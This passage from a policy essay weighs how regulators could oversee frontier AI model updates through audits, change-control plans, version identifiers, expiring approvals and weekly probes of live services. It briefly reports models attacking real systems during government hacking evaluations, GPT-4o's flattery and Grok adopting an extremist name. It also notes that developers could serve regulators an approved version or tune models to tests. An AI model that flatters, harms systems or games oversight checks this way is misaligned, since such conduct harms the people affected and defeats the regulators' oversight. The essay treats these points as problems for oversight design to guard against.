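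New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement in the RAISE Act, but the state dropped it during months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill, while trade groups opposed it, arguing that certified auditors, auditing methods and agreed safety standards didn't exist yet. The centre answers that there is time to develop them before 2028, and that checking a company against its own framework doesn't require agreement on how to measure a model's safety. The second point is convincing, but it also means the audit covers little beyond whether a company follows its own framework.

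Even so, an Illinois audit could settle some disputes that outsiders can't. The auditor may see unredacted documents, so it could establish whether OpenAI had assigned the risk tiers that were missing from its three system cards. It would have more trouble resolving the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, which depends on a disputed sentence in OpenAI's framework. Either answer might come a year after the release.

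The audit also covers the duty to publish a new report for a "substantially modified" model. An auditor could ask which updates the developer treated as minor and whether it followed its own framework's criteria. But SB 315, like California's law, doesn't require developers to record those decisions, so the auditor may have to rely on employees' memories.

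## What an update regime for AI models would need

Developers would have to record changes as they make them, because an auditor can't establish much about a past update from employees' memories. Someone outside the company would also have to be able to test the results. Some features of AI models make this easier than it is for charities or cars, and others make it harder.

### What is easier with AI, and what is harder

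Researchers drove a Volkswagen from Los Angeles to Seattle and back to find out how the company's cars behaved outside the laboratory. It is easier to test a hosted model, which runs on the AI company's servers and answers over the internet. An official can ask it 1,000 questions in an afternoon without telling the company.

A developer can also keep an exact copy of the approved model for years. An examiner can then put the same questions to that copy and the current version, whereas nobody can restore a charity to its 2019 state for comparison. Small changes are easier to see this way because neither version gets harder questions.

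On the other hand, AI models change much faster than heart devices. The devices in the earlier study averaged about 28 design changes per original approval, usually over many years, and an AI developer can make that many in a single year. Tests for AI models are also less settled than emissions tests, which measure grams of a known pollutant. OpenAI, for example, admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. And officials can't query the versions a company uses only internally unless the company gives them access.

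The political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2024) doubts that simply copying drug-style approval would suit the most capable AI models, because the product is difficult to define and some harms have a probability nobody can estimate. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, rejects the comparison more bluntly in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, because "AI models are not drugs". Both objections are stronger against a single examination of a finished product than against rules designed for products that keep changing. The US Food and Drug Administration now has some rules for changing products.

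### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

In December 2022, Congress let the FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without the supplement or new 510(k) clearance they would otherwise need.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the maker of an AI device describe the specific changes it plans, explain how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effect on the device's benefits and risks. The testing section includes the results a new version must achieve, so the maker can't set that standard after seeing how the version performed. Small changes that wouldn't need a new review anyway stay outside the plan, and the maker only has to document them.

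Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a consultancy's transcript of the previous edition, shows that a plan can also cover "continuous learning", in which software changes the model without a person approving each step. A regulator could treat a learning assistant such as the hypothetical CodeBot the same way. Since the regulator can't review thousands of tiny changes, it could approve the tests that the assistant must keep passing.

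The same document contains a safeguard against drift. A company that seeks 510(k) clearance by comparing its device with one that has a change plan must compare it with the version the FDA authorised, before any changes under the plan.

Few makers have used these plans so far. Of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had one, 15 of them in radiology, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. Most of these probably have no plan, since Congress created the option only recently.

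One detailed account of an update under a plan concerns Fibresolve, software that reads chest scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only the scan, while version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If those details are missing, the software uses version 1 instead.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients. Version 2 recognised the disease in 37 of the 83 patients who had it, compared with 34 for version 1, and correctly ruled it out in 191 of the other 217, compared with 188. The two versions disagreed about only ten patients.

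The plan required version 2 to meet the original targets of recognising more than 30% of patients with the disease and ruling it out in more than 80% of the others. It also required evidence that version 2 was less than 10 percentage points worse than version 1. On recognising the disease, version 2 was 3.6 points better, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better. It clearly passed, but the 10-point margin is generous. A version that was 3.6 points worse, with an interval extending to 9.1 points worse, would also have passed.

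Over many updates, the fixed targets matter more than the margin. If each version only had to stay within 10 points of the previous one, the share of patients recognised could fall from 41% to just over 31% and then to just over 21%. The 30% target would block the second drop.

Such a plan saves officials the most work when a maker intends to change its product often, because one review replaces many. But officials don't see the test results before the maker releases an update. Some of the people who tested Fibresolve's new version work for IMVARIA, the company that sells it. And if a company tried many candidate versions on the same 300 patients and kept the best, luck would inflate its result, just as it does for a developer that enters 27 variants in a public ranking. Nothing suggests that IMVARIA did this, but a rule for AI models should require fresh test questions to guard against it.

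A chatbot developer could write a similar plan for monthly retraining on user feedback. The developer might promise that each version will refuse at least 98% of a set of dangerous requests and score no more than one point below the approved snapshot on a list of other tests. But a chatbot has no single purpose like recognising one lung disease, so nobody can list everything worth testing. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o could have met the requirements of such a plan, unless a reviewer had thought to ask for a test of flattery.

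American AI laws also have no approval process that could include a plan. In California, a developer could put a plan in its frontier framework, which would make the plan's promises enforceable, but no official would have agreed that the tests were good enough.

### Three triggers for a new duty

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague phrases such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty. The last column of the table shows how the triggers apply to earlier examples.

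| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do | Where it might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A test score moves past a threshold, refusals change significantly, or a new dangerous ability appears | Evaluate the model again in full | CodeBot, as its refusals weaken |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift by more than a set amount | Update the documentation | GPT-4o's flattery |
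| Component | The system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools or computing budget change | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period | The old instructions in Grok's prompt |

The component trigger needs the least judgement. An engineer who edits the prompt only has to record the edit, not decide whether it is important. But a developer might make 1,000 changes a year, so software would have to write most of the log entries. An automatic log would also record changes the developer hadn't noticed, such as the old instructions in Grok's prompt.

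The drift trigger is useful for changes that nobody thought to test for, because it responds to any large shift in the answers, but it also produces false alarms. If a regulator runs the test weekly and chance alone sets it off 5% of the time, the regulator will get two or three false alarms a year for each unchanged service. A stricter threshold that chance sets off once in 1,000 tests would reduce this to about one every 19 years, but it would miss more real changes.

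The capability trigger is the most expensive of the three because a developer has to test every update to know whether it has reached the trigger. Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations and leave open which behaviours should count. They also expect developers to tune their models to the chosen tests while other behaviour drifts. Changing the test questions regularly, or giving qualified outsiders a secret set, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

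Outside testers need legal protection too, because several developers' terms of service could forbid the testing. Abraham and Bucknall recommend a safe harbour for people who benchmark models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the developer within a set period. The notice should come after the test so that the developer can't prepare for it.

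### Tying an evaluation to the version people use

A full re-evaluation helps customers only if they can tell that it covers the model they are using. A snapshot binding rule would require developers to give a fixed identifier for the evaluated version in their safety report and to let customers request that exact version. The service could also return the identifier with every answer.

The identifier should cover the whole system. A developer could compute separate content hashes, the kind of short code Replicate already uses, for the weights, the system prompt, the filters and the routing rules, then hash the list of those codes to produce the identifier. Changing a single comma in the prompt would change the identifier, and an examiner could use the list to find which part had changed.

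The list should also include the usage policy in force. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that ties its content policy to a particular model version, so an outsider can't tell which rules the tested version was supposed to follow.

Computing the codes takes almost no resources. Storing old snapshots takes more, and each stored copy is another that could be stolen. But a developer that changes its prompt 26 times and its weights five times in a year has to store only five sets of weights.

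Because the developer reports the code, a dishonest one could return the approved code while running a cheaper model. An examiner would still have to compare the public service's answers with ones saved during the evaluation. The code also doesn't cover material that a system fetches during a conversation. When Grok 4 found the "MechaHitler" joke on the web and adopted it as a surname, its code would not have changed.

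Even with these gaps, this design probably offers the most benefit for the effort of the five. It requires no new safety test and no agreement on what counts as dangerous, and it makes every other check more informative.

### Approvals that run out

If approvals expire, a model is re-examined even when nobody has noticed a change. In the earlier illustration, each update has a 2% chance of breaking a safety property. If a developer makes 31 updates a year, the property has about a 53% chance of lasting until a yearly renewal. With renewal every three months, or about eight updates, the chance is 85%.

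More frequent renewal quickly increases the staff time needed. If ten developers each had five models on the market, quarterly renewal would require 200 examinations a year. If the 40 specialists in the EU AI Office's safety unit did nothing else, they could spend a combined 320 hours on each examination, about two months of one person's work. They could save time by renewing a model without examining it again if its identifier hadn't changed, but not indefinitely, because users keep building new tools that can make an unchanged model more capable.

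A bigger problem is what happens when a model doesn't pass. On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration used export-control powers to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. The Institute for Law & AI says that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public, and it describes the decision as a de facto licensing regime. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that two of America's most capable models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days.

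A published expiry date would at least give customers months to prepare. But officials would still hesitate to switch off a model that hospitals and banks use every day, and if the developer knew this, it could treat renewal as a formality.

A milder penalty would be to freeze the model. The developer could keep offering the last approved snapshot but couldn't update it, apart from urgent fixes, until a new version passed. An AI developer can restore an old model in about a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, whereas the IRS can't send a charity back to last year's programme. If examiners found that the approved snapshot was itself dangerous, the regulator would need the power to withdraw it.

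### Testing the live service

Suppose a developer logs 300 updates in a year and a regulator has the staff to retest 15 of them, chosen at random, so each update has a 5% chance of a retest. If the developer can save $5 million by calling a significant update minor and skipping the evaluation, the fine and other losses from being caught must total at least $100 million to remove the financial incentive to mislabel it, even if retests catch every mislabeled update.

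An update that the developer leaves off the log cannot be sampled, so the developer has a reason to omit the updates it least wants tested.

The regulator can deal with this by also testing the live service. Every week, an official asks the public product a set of questions through an ordinary customer account and compares the answers with earlier ones. Suppose each test has a 30% chance of detecting a given change, independently of the others. The chance that ten tests all miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the regulator has a 97% chance of detecting a change that lasts ten weeks. That chance falls to 76% for a change that lasts four weeks and 30% for one that lasts a week.

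Weekly probes would usually miss very short changes. The July 2025 fault in Grok lasted 16 hours, so a weekly probe at a random time would have had about a 10% chance of running during it and a 3% chance of detecting it. The public noticed that fault immediately, but a short change that affected only rare requests could go unnoticed.

The 97% is also too high, because the probes probably aren't independent. If an official asks the same questions every week and the change doesn't affect the answers, the tenth probe will miss it just as the first did. Suppose half of all changes each have a 60% chance of being noticed each week, and the other half have no chance. The average is still 30% a week, but after ten weeks the regulator will have found only about 50% of the changes.

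A developer could keep the regulator from seeing a changed model, deliberately or not. It might recognise the regulator's account and send it the approved version. It might also offer a new version only in some countries or to some users, as companies often do to compare two versions. The regulator should therefore vary its questions, accounts, locations and times.

Probes and logs work much better together than separately. When a probe detects a change, an official looks for a matching entry in the log. If there is one, the official can decide whether to retest the update. If there isn't, the developer has to explain the change. The regulator can therefore scrutinise companies that report nothing, as Kaplow and Shavell's model implies it should.

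Better detection still doesn't replace a serious fine. Even certain discovery wouldn't make California's $1 million maximum outweigh a saving of $5 million.

### Who can demand access

A regulator can run the weekly probes with little more than a paid account and protection from the developer's terms of service. It needs legal powers or the developer's consent to test a model without its filters, query snapshots that are no longer on sale, or examine internal versions.

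The EU's AI Office has such powers over models on the European market. Britain's AI Security Institute doesn't, although *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. In the United States, developers work with the federal testing centre voluntarily, and OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says they have "partnered" with it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) favours a voluntary testing period and finds it unclear what legal authority would let a president impose a mandatory one. If that is right, permanent access would need an act of Congress.

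Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) proposes a much stronger system, in which the government would examine each covered developer from the outset, test its models and inspect its safety practices. Examiners would check whether the developer's own framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it. This would close a gap in the Illinois audits, which a developer can pass by promising very little.

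Official testing also carries risks. Britain's AI Security Institute paused its riskiest hacking evaluations after models attacked real people's systems during its tests. Before restarting them, it had to tighten controls on internet access, monitor tests as they ran and redesign some of them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By 1 October it could resume most of its work. A regulator that relied on regular tests of hacking ability would have gone several weeks without them, so it needs a second laboratory or a rule for what happens when testing stops.

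### How much to require now

Many people who want more oversight of AI still think it is too early for most of these designs. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is a good argument against writing detailed test thresholds into a statute, because a score that seems alarming now could be ordinary within a year.

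But Bailey's argument supports more disclosure than the current state laws require. Identifiers and logs let readers match a developer's published results to the product it sells, without prescribing how safe a model must be. Without that match, even an honest report can mislead. Expiring approvals are harder to reconcile with a transparency-first approach, because an official has to decide what counts as a pass.

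Ziosi and twelve co-authors reach a similar position in their November 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. They propose trusting developers but verifying their claims, and using the resulting evidence to write better laws. They expect further legislation after California's SB 53. They also want the government to receive enough information about serious incidents, and they want a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

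Update logs would provide this kind of evidence. If three of the 15 randomly retested updates proved significant after the developer had called them minor, the estimated error rate would be 20%, though with so few retests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 48%. If ten developers each had this result, for a total of 30 errors in 150 retests, the range would narrow to roughly 14% to 27%. Legislators could then use estimated error rates rather than anecdotes to decide whether to keep trusting developers' judgement.

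SB 53 doesn't require the logs, so it produces no such figures. The study is right that a law can start by gathering evidence, but SB 53 doesn't gather the evidence that would show whether self-classification works.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models in training. This would address a different gap, which is that outsiders can't see these models. OpenAI also wants stronger security throughout development. Britain's AI Security Institute agrees that risks now appear earlier in development, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is seeking only to help develop best practice, not to mandate requirements.

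OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. But The Next Web reported that the company had not said whether it would monitor models in training if California didn't require it. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, wants a national law with mandatory standards and a mechanism for pausing development. In September the company backed California bills on independent safety assessments and auditor standards, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

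OpenAI's proposed monitoring would catch an attack more easily than a gradual change. If staff fine-tuned an internal model every day for a month and nothing went wrong, OpenAI would have no incident to report and no new duty to retest the model. A regulator would also need the log of internal modifications that Kwon and Casper recommend.

### Cost, secrecy, urgent fixes and open models

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI's new safeguards required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that such requirements could become a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller rivals. A year earlier, OpenAI had told California's governor that large firms could absorb compliance costs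 that young companies often couldn't.

This is a reason to limit who has to comply, as SB 53 already does by reserving its heavier duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. An update regime that cost $10 million a year would take 0.02% of revenue from a company with $50 billion, but 2% from one at the threshold, which would still be a noticeable expense. A regulator could start with automatic logs and identifiers, which are cheap, and require full re-evaluations only from the developers of the most capable models.

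Companies also have good reasons to keep some changes secret. An attacker could use a detailed description of a new filter to get around it, and a rival could copy a clever prompt. A hash reveals practically nothing about the file behind it, so developers could publish the hashes, the dates and the kind of component changed, and give the full log only to the regulator. Americans for Responsible Innovation likewise wants federal officials to be kept regularly informed in confidence. A regulator with these logs would hold valuable secrets from several competitors, so it would need security as good as theirs.

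A strong objection to requiring permission before an update is that it could delay safety fixes. Developers could instead be allowed to make urgent fixes immediately, as long as they log each one within a day and test it properly within two weeks. They would be tempted to call ordinary updates urgent, so the regulator should track how often each developer does this and require it to restore the old version if the test results are late. An official would need to be able to waive that requirement when restoring the old version would bring back a dangerous flaw.

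Open-weight models are the hardest case. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't update downloaded copies, and people who modify them don't have to tell the developer what they changed. Open models also catch up with closed ones quickly. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

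Regulators have some reason to retest every update of a closed model even if anyone will be able to download a similar ability within half a year, though critics can fairly question the practice. Several months are valuable when defenders use them to repair software. Many duties also have nothing to do with rare and dangerous abilities. For example, a bank that uses a hosted model wants to know when the model's behaviour changes, however capable the open alternatives are.

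Companies that host open models for customers could follow the same rules on logs and identifiers, and checking them would be easier because anyone can download the original weights and compare. No update regime will work for private copies. The examination before release has to be stricter for an open model than for a closed one because it is the last chance to prevent a mistake.
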